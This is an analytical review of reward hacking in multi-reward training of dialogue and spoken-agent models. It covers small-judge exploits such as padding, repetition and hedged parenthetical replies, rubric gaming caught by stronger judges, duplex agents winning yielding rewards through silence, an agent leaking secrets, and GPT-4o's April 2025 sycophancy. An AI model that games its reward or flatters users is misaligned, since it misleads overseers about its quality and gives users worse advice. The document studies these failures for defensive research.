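Developers often use a language model as a judge because no answer key can measure how much a question helps later in a conversation. They can write a separate prompt for each quality and use each resulting score as a component of the reward, or they can give the judge a *rubric*, a list of criteria that it marks in a single pass.

Writing a prompt for a new quality is easy, but the judge may be poor at scoring that quality. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) had people score 50 replies on four qualities and compared those scores with a judge's. Even with Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, the correlation with people's scores was only 0.34 for the intention behind a reply and 0.35 for style, so they dropped both qualities. They kept similarity of meaning and completeness of information, where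 the correlations were above 0.5.

Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, replaced Claude during training because Claude was too expensive. Its scores on the two remaining qualities had correlations above 0.5 with Claude's, but this doesn't guarantee that they agree with people's. If Qwen's correlation with Claude and Claude's correlation with people are both 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

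### Credit for single turns

A judge can score a finished conversation as a whole, but training has to make particular utterances more or less likely. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide credit for the score among the utterances. They used SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. In one scene, Naomi tries to persuade Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night.

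OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10, and relationship and financial benefit from −5 to 5. Secret-keeping and respect for social rules run from −10 to 0, so a character can only lose points on them.

The trained agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had first learned to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. To assign credit, GPT-4o read each complete conversation and rated how much every utterance by one character had contributed. The reward for utterance t is

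$$r_t = G \times A_t$$

where G is the score for the conversation and A_t is the contribution, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this *direct* rule with three others. Suppose a conversation scores 9 for goal completion, and GPT-4o rates a greeting 0, a small concession 1 and a decisive offer 3, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The last column gives the actual goal scores after training on 14 hard scenarios, where the starting model scored 6.76.

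| Rule | Greeting | Concession | Offer | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every utterance gets the full score | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.61 |
| Singular: the key utterance gets everything | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: the utterances share the score | 0 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 0 | 3 | 9 | 7.21 |

Only the direct rule improved on the starting model. Under the scaled rule, the utterances in a conversation share a fixed total reward, so a good offer gets less reward when the conversation has many other good moves. The direct rule doesn't have this problem.

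GPT-4o assigns credit after seeing how the conversation ends, but during training each utterance must be scored before anyone has replied to it. So Yu and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the credit from the utterance and the dialogue before it. They then used GRPO to train the agent one turn at a time. The agent scored 7.81 with the full method, which combines several dimensions, but only 6.69 when GPT-4o assigned credit without seeing what came next.

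The ratings are GPT-4o's opinion of which utterances mattered, since nobody replayed the conversations without a given utterance. Four people labelled 20 conversations and agreed fairly well with GPT-4o. Their labels correlated with its ratings at 0.64 to 0.77 and with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. A later method for the same tasks, *SAVOIR* (2026), assigns credit using Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages what an utterance adds to different combinations of the others.

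The full method averages the credit for goal completion, relationship and knowledge, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1. The paper's formula doesn't specify whether the minimum and maximum for this rescaling come from one conversation or from the whole dataset. If they come from one conversation, the score G cancels:

$$\frac{GA_t - GA_{\min}}{GA_{\max} - GA_{\min}} = \frac{A_t - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

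The best utterance in a failed negotiation would then earn as much as the best one in a successful negotiation.

### Was the evaluating judge independent?

Training on the three dimensions instead of goal completion alone raised the goal score from 7.21 to 7.81. Yu and colleagues claim that using several dimensions also reduces reward hacking, as Saleh and colleagues argued in 2019. But GPT-4o wrote the example conversations, assigned the credit and gave these scores, so the main evaluation was not independent of the training.

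The researchers therefore had four other language models score the conversations. The three-dimension agent beat the goal-only agent under all of them, by 0.56 to 0.90 points, so the gain wasn't specific to GPT-4o. The judges could still share a preference, perhaps for longer utterances, which GPT-4 had favoured in Kim and Seo's experiments. The starting model used 37 words per utterance, the goal-only agent 52 and the three-dimension agent 77. Yu and colleagues present the longer utterances as a sign of richer conversation, but a comparison at equal length would have helped to rule out a length bias.

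Human annotators also scored goal completion in 28 conversations per agent, without knowing which agent was which.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier training method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal completion only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

GPT-4o and the annotators rated the goal-only agent above the earlier method by almost the same margin (0.37 and 0.39). Adding the two dimensions raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 but the annotators' by only 0.09, which is too small to mean much with 28 conversations. The human ratings therefore support training with credit for each utterance much more strongly than they support adding dimensions.

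The advantage also depended on the conversation partner. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the other character, the three-dimension agent led the goal-only agent by only 0.10 on goals and averaged lower across all seven dimensions (3.24 against 3.43).

None of these tests shows that rewarding several dimensions reduced hacking, because none shows that the goal-only agent had hacked its reward. Hacking is possible in this environment, since *One Model, All Roles*, which trains agents there by having them talk to each other, lists it as a practical challenge. Testing the claim would require a single-reward agent whose score had risen while people's ratings of it had not.

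### Learning to satisfy a small judge

Gandhi and colleagues found a clear case. Their model predicted the next line in conversations from DailyDialog, the dataset that Moskovitz and colleagues had used. Qwen2.5-3B was both the policy and the judge. The judge compared each predicted line with the person's actual line and awarded up to 1 point for similarity of meaning and up to 1 for completeness of information. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on the sum of the two scores.

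In one version the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, and in the other it replied directly. The table compares the judge's reward, out of 2, with two unrewarded measures. One is the average log-probability the model gave to the real human line, where values closer to zero are better. The other is how often people preferred the model's line to the real one in a blind comparison.

| Training | Judge's reward at the end | Log-probability of the real line | Win rate against the real line |
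|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no reasoning | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |

The blind comparisons, with 100 replies per model, show that the replies had become worse. The log-probabilities alone wouldn't prove this, because reinforcement learning often concentrates a policy on a few kinds of reply, which makes any particular human line less likely even if those replies are good.

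Gandhi and colleagues list several tricks that the models learned:

- very long replies;
- needless reaffirmation of what the other speaker had said;
- superfluous clarifying questions;
- several possible replies in one, with the alternatives in parentheses;
- verbatim repetition of recent lines.

Most of these make sense as ways to earn the two rewards. A model without access to what the person said is more likely to cover the right information if it says more, and parentheses let it include several guesses at once. Neither reward penalized the extra material, so adding the completeness reward to the similarity reward did not discourage it.

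The researchers blocked some of the simpler tricks with filters. They also added a reward based on length, but this introduced other hacks, which they don't describe. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which had not supplied any rewards, though the paper gives no figures for this.

Their remedy was to drop the judge and train the model to make the real human lines more probable. For the version with reasoning, they maximised

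$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \ln p(y \mid x, z)$$

where x is the conversation so far, y is the line that the person said and z is reasoning sampled from the model. Reasoning earns more reward if it makes the real line more likely. This model reached a log-probability of −1.24 and a win rate of 49.75%. Ordinary training on the human lines, without reasoning, reached −1.72 and 47.25%. With 100 replies per model, the difference in win rates could easily be chance, but both methods did far better than the judge. The remedy suits a model that is supposed to sound like the people in its data. It is less useful for an assistant that should give better advice than those people would.

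### Checking with a stronger judge

The result with Claude suggests that a stronger judge could help detect hacking during training if it graded some of the same replies at regular intervals and its scores were never used as a reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rubric Dropout* with models trained on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and every 20 steps both it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded replies to questions from a different dataset. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training reply.

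On the medical questions, both scores rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, Claude's score dropped about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The scores move in opposite directions, which is a warning sign of reward hacking. A large gap alone may only mean that one judge is stricter. If Claude always gave 30 points less than GPT-4o-mini, its curve would be lower but would still rise and fall with GPT-4o-mini's. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the replies change, which would weaken this argument. They therefore examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited, and found signs of template-like shortcuts.

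They also tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no criterion would earn a reward every time. With half the criteria removed, their largest model received an average score of 57.4% from Claude on the science questions late in training, compared with 50.4% with the full rubric. Its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method only slowed the hacking.

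Researchers can test a check for reward hacking by planting a fault in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight set-ups, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell.

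Wang and colleagues' results also show how an outside judge can fail to detect the problem. After training with the bonus for self-praise, one model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares replies, rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored the same habits.

One safeguard is to use several judges from different companies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recheck the criteria that a model's training judge had newly marked as satisfied. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between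 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

Even a panel like this will miss a fault in the rubric if it grades with it. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three judges to compare the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the model it had started from. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether they were correct or avoided a fault. The completeness reward in the dialogue experiment had the same bias towards saying more.

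A developer should therefore have the outside judges grade some replies without the rubric. These studies used medical and scientific questions, so they don't show how well such judges would detect hacking in ordinary conversation. In that setting, even Claude's ratings of style and intention agreed only modestly with people's ratings.

### Facts and natural speech in a sales bot

In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance used a method called MORE to train dialogue systems for customer service and sales calls. In the sales calls, the bot offers people an interest-free coupon for a loan. It has to get each person's credit limit and interest rate right while sounding natural on the phone.

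One group of rewards covers reasoning about the customer's account. The model fills in missing details, such as a credit limit, and does calculations, such as the interest on a loan for 30 days. A program checks these answers and gives 1 or 0. The other group covers the reply. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, scores it for naturalness, consistency with the context, faithfulness to the conversation and coverage of the user's needs, and checks it for repetition. ROUGE compares the reply's wording with a human agent's.

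Adding the two groups of rewards together made training less stable. The standard deviation of reasoning performance rose from 0.030 when the model trained on reasoning alone to 0.073 under joint training. Average performance on both reasoning and reply quality was also lower than when the model trained on each alone. The greater variation fits the paper's explanation that the two groups of rewards pulled the model in different directions, but it isn't a sign of reward hacking. Some examples improved under joint training, so the two aims don't always conflict.

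MORE handles the two groups separately. In each round, it first trains the model on the account questions and freezes a copy. It then trains the model on the reply rewards, with a KL penalty for moving away from the frozen copy rather than from the original model. The bot answers customers without writing out any reasoning, which keeps it fast.

The weights on the reply rewards adapt during training. The program ranks the rewards by the size of their gradients, which measure how strongly each reward would change the model at that moment, and gives more weight to those with larger gradients. With four rewards, the weights would be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Unlike AMRP, discussed in the previous section, this rule does not favour neglected rewards. If a reward had the largest gradient because of an easy trick, the rule would give the trick more weight.

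The table gives DeepSeek-R1's scores on the sales data, where higher is better.

| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Both groups of rewards trained together | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Reply rewards only | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| No adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.48 |

Joint training made replies less natural and less faithful than training on the reply rewards alone, but it improved the reasoning score, so part of the loss was a trade-off. MORE did better on all four measures, but it was trained to raise the same kinds of score. Ratings from professional annotators are a better check. They judged 241 replies per model as satisfactory or not, and also put MORE ahead of the comparison methods.

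ByteDance then ran a 14-day experiment with real customers. In the sales calls, the overall share of users who completed a transaction or other action in the app that day rose by 16.53% relative to the old system, and by 30.09% among users who answered the phone. In customer service, user satisfaction rose by 1.12% and transfers to human agents fell by 1.83%.

The company produced these results itself, and the paper reports no outside confirmation. The old sales system followed a fixed script, and the old customer-service system retrieved prepared answers. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of replacing them with a language model trained by MORE, but not how much of that benefit came from the way MORE combines rewards. Conversion was not a training reward, so the bot can't have raised it just by earning high scores from DeepSeek-R1. But conversion is a poor measure of whether the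 customer was well served, because a misleading promise about interest could also persuade someone to take a loan. Li and colleagues warn that developers must balance conversion against transparent and accurate information.

### Closing one loophole and opening another

The length reward in the dialogue experiment was the only component in these three projects that researchers added in response to a hack they had seen. It stopped that hack but led to others. By contrast, the penalties for repetition and irrelevance in Kim and Seo's experiment had largely stopped the tricks they targeted. The difference may lie in what the components measured. A limit on length reduces the reward for padding, but a short reply can still flatter the judge or repeat the last speaker.

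In *Sotopia-RL*, adding relationship and knowledge rewards to the goal reward made the agent worse at keeping secrets, which the goal scores don't reflect. Across all 90 scenarios, the secret-keeping score fell from −0.06 with the goal reward alone to −0.61 with all three. Leaking a critical secret lowers the score by 10 points, so −0.61 is equivalent to one such leak in about 6% of conversations. Agents trained on relationship or knowledge alone scored −0.03, so neither reward caused the leaks by itself. The combined agent also talked much more, which may have given it more chances to leak a secret. The reward did not include secret-keeping, so nothing in training discouraged leaks.

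Yu and colleagues also added believability as a fourth dimension. On the hard scenarios, the goal score dropped to 6.30, below that of the starting model, and believability fell from 9.01 before training to 8.78. They suggest that believability has little to do with reaching a goal and made the reward model harder to train. Chance may also have played a part. Doubling the weight on goals in the three-part reward produced a goal score of 7.05, although one would expect a score between those for equal weights (7.81) and for the goal reward alone (7.21). Differences of half a point between single training runs may therefore not mean much.

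MORE provides evidence of interference between rewards. Joint training made results worse and less stable, and moving the reasoning rewards into a separate stage helped, but MORE doesn't report that either change introduced or removed a reward hack. Its checks for repetition might have prevented one, since repeating earlier lines was one of the hacks in the dialogue experiment. To find out, ByteDance would have to train the bot without those checks and have people compare its replies with those of the original bot.

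## Spoken agents that must listen, yield and keep talking

ByteDance's sales bot had to sound natural on the phone, but its rewards covered only what it said. A spoken agent also has to decide when to speak. Many voice assistants wait until the user has finished. A *full-duplex* agent listens while it speaks, so it can stop when the user interrupts.

Several of the models below build on Moshi, an open model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. In each 80-millisecond frame, Moshi takes in the user's audio and produces its own, along with text that guides the speech. When it has no new word to add, it writes a padding symbol, so the choice between words and padding largely controls when it talks. Training on timing therefore changes the same text probabilities that determine the answer. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *HiPLEX* that training on timing alone improved the timing but lowered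 the judged quality of the answers.

### Telling "wait" from "mm-hm"

A spoken agent should stop when the user interrupts with "Wait, what about the price?", but keep talking through background noise and *backchannels*, which are short signs of attention such as "mm-hm". Interruptions and backchannels both begin as a second voice over the agent's own, and the agent has to react before it has heard much of either. An agent that stops more readily for any sound will handle interruptions better and backchannels worse.

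Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, separate these effects with a method from signal detection theory. Let I be the share of interruptions after which the agent stops within two seconds, and B the share of backchannels after which it wrongly stops. Then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(I) - \Phi^{-1}(B) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(I) + \Phi^{-1}(B)\big]$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the agent tells the two sounds apart better, and a higher c means it stops less readily. If the method's assumptions hold, an agent that simply becomes readier to stop has a lower c and the same d′.

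This is roughly what happened to Moshi. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for staying silent while the user paused, answering promptly, giving its own backchannels and responding quickly after an interruption. A model judge also scored what it said. On a standard benchmark, its average delay after an interruption fell from 1.38 seconds to less than half a second. But no reward covered the user's backchannels. When Hu and colleagues tested the released model, it stopped for 59.4% of interruptions, up from 47.2% before training, and for 40.7% of backchannels, up from 27.1%. Its bias against stopping (c) fell from 0.34 to 0.00, while its ability to tell interruptions from backchannels (d′) barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.47.

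Hu and colleagues also let each model answer one question and then played it 100 seconds of silence. Moshi talked for about 13 seconds of the silence before the reward training and 52 seconds after.

### Why silence scores well on yielding

A reward for yielding usually depends on whether the agent is still talking after the user cuts in. In *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a penalty that grows the longer the agent keeps talking after an interruption, beyond a short allowance. An agent that stops within the allowance scores 0, the maximum, but so does an agent that never spoke. Their full reward therefore also has separate terms for starting a turn and for giving backchannels, which an agent can earn only by speaking.

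*ASPIRin* (2026) multiplies a score for not talking over the user by a score for answering promptly, so an agent that scores zero on either earns nothing. For testing, *DuplexAct* (2026) treats stopping and holding the floor as separate actions, because recording only whether a model is speaking or silent isn't enough.

### What SteerDuplex rewards

*SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and the University of Maryland, built a rule against this shortcut into its reward. The researchers first trained Moshi on recorded and synthetic conversations, partly to make it follow spoken requests about tone, persona and speed, and then used two stages of reinforcement learning to improve its timing.

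| Component | Weight | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 1.0 each | Pauses, turns and backchannels |
| Yielding, and recovering afterwards | 1.0 each | Interruptions |
| Robustness to noise | 1.0 | Noise |
| Model judge's score for the transcript | 0.75 | Turns and interruptions |
| Response continuity, with a target of 4 seconds | 0.5 | Mainly turns and interruptions |
| Continuation bonus, with a target of 4 seconds (second stage only) | 2.0 | Noise and the user's backchannels |

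The agent can earn credit for handling an interruption only if it was speaking beforehand. This rule excludes an agent that stays quiet until the interruption is over and then answers, which the separate check for silent or damaged audio would miss. An agent could still satisfy the rule by saying "Well" and stopping, so the continuity component rewards a longer first response.

The continuation bonus may also have a loophole. The transcript judge doesn't grade the noise and backchannel examples, so an agent could earn the bonus there by talking for four seconds, regardless of what it says. The paper doesn't report this happening.

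A benchmark with 498 examples shows how the two stages changed the agent's behaviour:

| Model | Responds correctly to an interruption | Continues after the user's backchannel | Recovers after background speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 71.4% | 60% |
| After the first stage | 80.5% | 65.3% | 53% |
| After the second stage | 82.5% | 80.6% | 59% |

The first stage improved the handling of interruptions but may have made the agent too ready to stop in other situations. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop for backchannels was only six of 98 examples. The second stage, which added the bonus and more backchannel examples, more than reversed the drop. In a separate test, the finished agent also spoke during the user's pauses much less often than before reinforcement learning (9% against 26.5%).

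It still yielded too easily in some longer conversations. In everyday tasks it ended 32.3% of its utterances while the other speaker was talking, up from 23.6% before reinforcement learning. Its average turn-taking score did not reflect this, rising slightly from 4.18 to 4.19. When two model judges rescored a common set of conversations, both sets of scores showed a small decline instead.

### Training on one reward at a time

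Tyagi and colleagues also trained five small models that were not stages of SteerDuplex. Four learned from one kind of reward each, and the fifth learned from a mixture. The four *single-reward probes* show what each reward encourages when nothing else restrains the model. The researchers took 96 outputs from each of the five models, counted the empty ones and scored all of them on a shared test of conversational behaviour.

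| Training reward | Reward reached | Empty outputs | Score on the shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, judged from the transcript | 0.329 | 47 | 0.055 |
| Delivery, judged against a reference recording | 0.336 | 41 | 0.000 |
| Audio quality | 0.522 | 41 | 0.000 |
| Promptness | 0.670 | 25 | 0.000 |
| Mixture | 0.554 | 4 | 0.371 |

The rewards in the second column measure different things, so only the other columns can be used to compare the models. The model trained on promptness scored 0.670 on its own reward and zero on the shared test. A quarter of its outputs were empty, and the rest evidently contained speech that didn't suit the conversation.

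A developer can use probes like these to find which failures a component doesn't prevent, then check whether another component does. They are weaker evidence that mixing rewards prevents hacking, because the mixture included a reward for interaction, which is close to what the shared test measures, and no probe used that reward alone. As in Kim and Seo's experiment, the gain may have come from including the right component rather than from combining several. The comparison also leaves out the model before reward training, so it doesn't show how many of the empty outputs the training caused.

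### More training, less continuation

SteerDuplex got worse at continuing to speak when its second training stage ran for longer. Between an earlier and a later snapshot, the interruption reward on development conversations rose from 0.450 to 0.793. Over the same stage, the time the agent kept talking after a backchannel fell from 3.20 to 2.00 seconds, below the 2.60 seconds measured before reinforcement learning. The reward for robustness to noise, which includes continued speech, fell from 1.96 to 0.77. These declines occurred even though the continuation bonus had twice the weight of the yielding reward.

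An agent that earns credit for yielding by staying silent is hacking the reward, because it never yields. The later decline in continued speech looks more like a trade-off. By then the agent had to speak before it could earn the credit, so its higher interruption reward probably came at least partly from actually stopping when interrupted. The loss of continued speech was real too, but no independent test of the later snapshot confirms that it handled interruptions better.

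Tyagi and colleagues describe the pattern as interference between the objectives but say they haven't isolated its mechanism. They have only two snapshots from one run, with no confidence intervals. They do point to the problem behind shortcut lock-in, which is that tied scores within a group have no influence on training. If the agent has become so ready to stop that all its replies to a backchannel break off immediately, that group doesn't train it to continue, while the interruption examples keep rewarding quick stops.

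Such groups can be common. When Hu and colleagues trained another model, Lychee-FD, with GRPO, all the valid replies received the same reward in 72% of the training examples. SteerDuplex measures continuation in seconds instead of marking it right or wrong, so exact ties should be rarer. Jung and colleagues solve the problem for some rewards by giving every reply a fixed negative advantage when the whole group fails.

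Nor is it clear that an agent has to give up one ability for the other. Hu and colleagues avoid groups altogether. Their method reads the probability p_k that the model will stop at each decision in the two seconds after the user makes a sound, and computes the chance that it stops at all:

$$S = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_K)$$

If the model makes five decisions with a 20% chance of stopping at each, S, the chance that it stops at least once, is about 67%. Training raises ln S after an interruption and ln(1 − S) after a backchannel. The logarithm keeps the training signal strong even when the model almost always gets an example wrong. After training, Lychee-FD stopped for 95.9% of interruptions, up from 85.3%, and for 12.8% of backchannels, down from 50.5%. Both error rates also fell in the other three models trained this way.

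Ordinary GRPO didn't lower both errors on any of the four. But the comparison favours the new method, which saw more distinct examples and had extra terms for timing, while GRPO used the new method's learning rate instead of one tuned for it. The new method's improvement over the starting models is still good evidence that those models were below the Pareto front. Whether the same was true of SteerDuplex is unknown, because the method needs an explicit decision to stop, which Moshi doesn't make.

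### Training on preferences for meaning, sound and emotion

An earlier project had more success with several rewards at once. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, published in January 2026, Arora, Tian and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. This method learns from fixed pairs of replies. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, it minimises

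$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. The constant β controls how sharply the loss responds to this difference.

The researchers generated replies to recorded telephone conversations and built a separate set of pairs of replies for each quality. A language model judged meaning, an automatic estimator rated audio quality, and a speech recogniser checked intelligibility. For emotion, a network compared the agent's voice with that of the person in the original call. In the pairs for audio quality, intelligibility and emotion, both recordings contained the same words, so those pairs couldn't reward a change in content.

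| Measure | Before | Trained on that quality alone | Trained on all but emotion | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score for meaning (higher is better) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Estimated audio quality (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Word error rate | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Average rank for emotion (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | – | 3.00 |

Joint training improved the first three measures but worsened the one for emotion. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for meaning encouraged safe, generic replies with less feeling. In one example, a user mentioned a problem from when she started teaching, and the trained agent answered "Yeah, I think that's true." Dataset size may also have mattered. The researchers simply pooled the pairs, so each quality's share of the data acted as a rough weight, and only 13% of the 165,700 pairs were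 for emotion.

Some of these gains could be reward hacking. The study used the same audio-quality estimator to choose the training pairs and score the results, and it judged meaning with models from the same family. It reports no human ratings.

### Why the two projects differ

SteerDuplex sampled new replies throughout reinforcement learning, so training could reinforce any shortcut it found and make that shortcut more common in later replies. Arora and colleagues' model learned from replies generated in advance, so it had fewer chances to find one. Training on fixed pairs can still cover timing. In *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) had already built more than 150,000 pairs covering both content and timing for a full-duplex model.

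The amount of training may also have contributed. Arora and colleagues reported results after two passes through their pairs, whereas SteerDuplex declined only when training continued past a good point. The two papers give no common measure of how far each model moved from its starting point, so we can't tell which one training changed more.

The qualities also differed. A voice can become clearer without the answer becoming less sensible, but a duplex model has to stop for interruptions and keep talking through backchannels, which begin with similar sounds. Arora and colleagues also trained a duplex model, and its score from the judge of meaning rose from 5.95 to 6.00. They didn't test how it handled interruptions or backchannels, so it could have had the same conflict as SteerDuplex without affecting the reported gains.

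## User approval in ChatGPT's reward in April 2025

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI updated the chatbot's default model, GPT-4o. The company withdrew the update within days because of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or good advice. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained the withdrawal in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

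### What went into the update

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one new model. Its reinforcement learning uses several reward signals with different weights, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

The April update changed, among other things, the use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

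The ratings may not have been new to training. In the earlier post, OpenAI describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as one of the ways it usually trains models, and says that this update focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights or the data, or say what the main signal measured, so outsiders can't check the explanation. The arithmetic is plausible, though. Suppose the main signal favours a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.20, and each of three changes adds 0.08 in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the candid reply ahead by 0.12, so testing each change separately would reveal no problem, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.04.

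The main reward can also lose influence when developers add rewards that neither encourage nor discourage flattery. By the formula that Ichihara and colleagues derived for GRPO, adding one uncorrelated reward with the same spread lowers the correlation between the advantage and the original reward from 1 to 0.71. This weakens any restraint on flattery that the original reward provided, even though its weight is unchanged.

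### The checks before release

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, the new model had generally done well in offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model and compares their behaviour with that of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who try out each new model said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users,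 but hadn't made this research part of the process.

The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which all reflect whether people like the model. If training has taught a model to win approval, a test of approval will show an improvement. The staff's impressions were closer to a held-out measure.

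Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, describe a further step in which engineers built many versions of the update, narrowed them down to the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. A version called HH stood out because, according to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. This process resembles best-of-n sampling, but it selects among whole models instead of replies. Even if none of the versions had learned from user ratings, choosing the one that users liked best would have favoured the more flattering ones.

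Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, differ from OpenAI on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but the employees' account makes the decision look worse.

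The rollback may also have been less complete than it sounded. OpenAI said the restored version gave more balanced replies. According to the reporters, it was GG, a version from late March and one of the versions that chief executive Sam Altman described as too sycophantic. The company kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Outsiders have offered other explanations. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) suspected the memory feature. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. The newsletter Interconnects quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a prompt also rates the reply. Thumbs ratings work that way, and so did Anthropic's early comparisons, in which crowdworkers judged replies to their own messages. *Locating Sycophancy Across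 Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of that data by Sharma and others, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Testing Schulman's idea would require comparing those choices with the choices of people who hadn't written the prompts.

### What people like in advice

Users' ratings would be a good reward if people liked the advice that served them best. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether this is true of advice about conflicts between people.

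They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. Across general requests for advice, the models did so 48% more often than people. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, yet the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of them on average. The Decoder described one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

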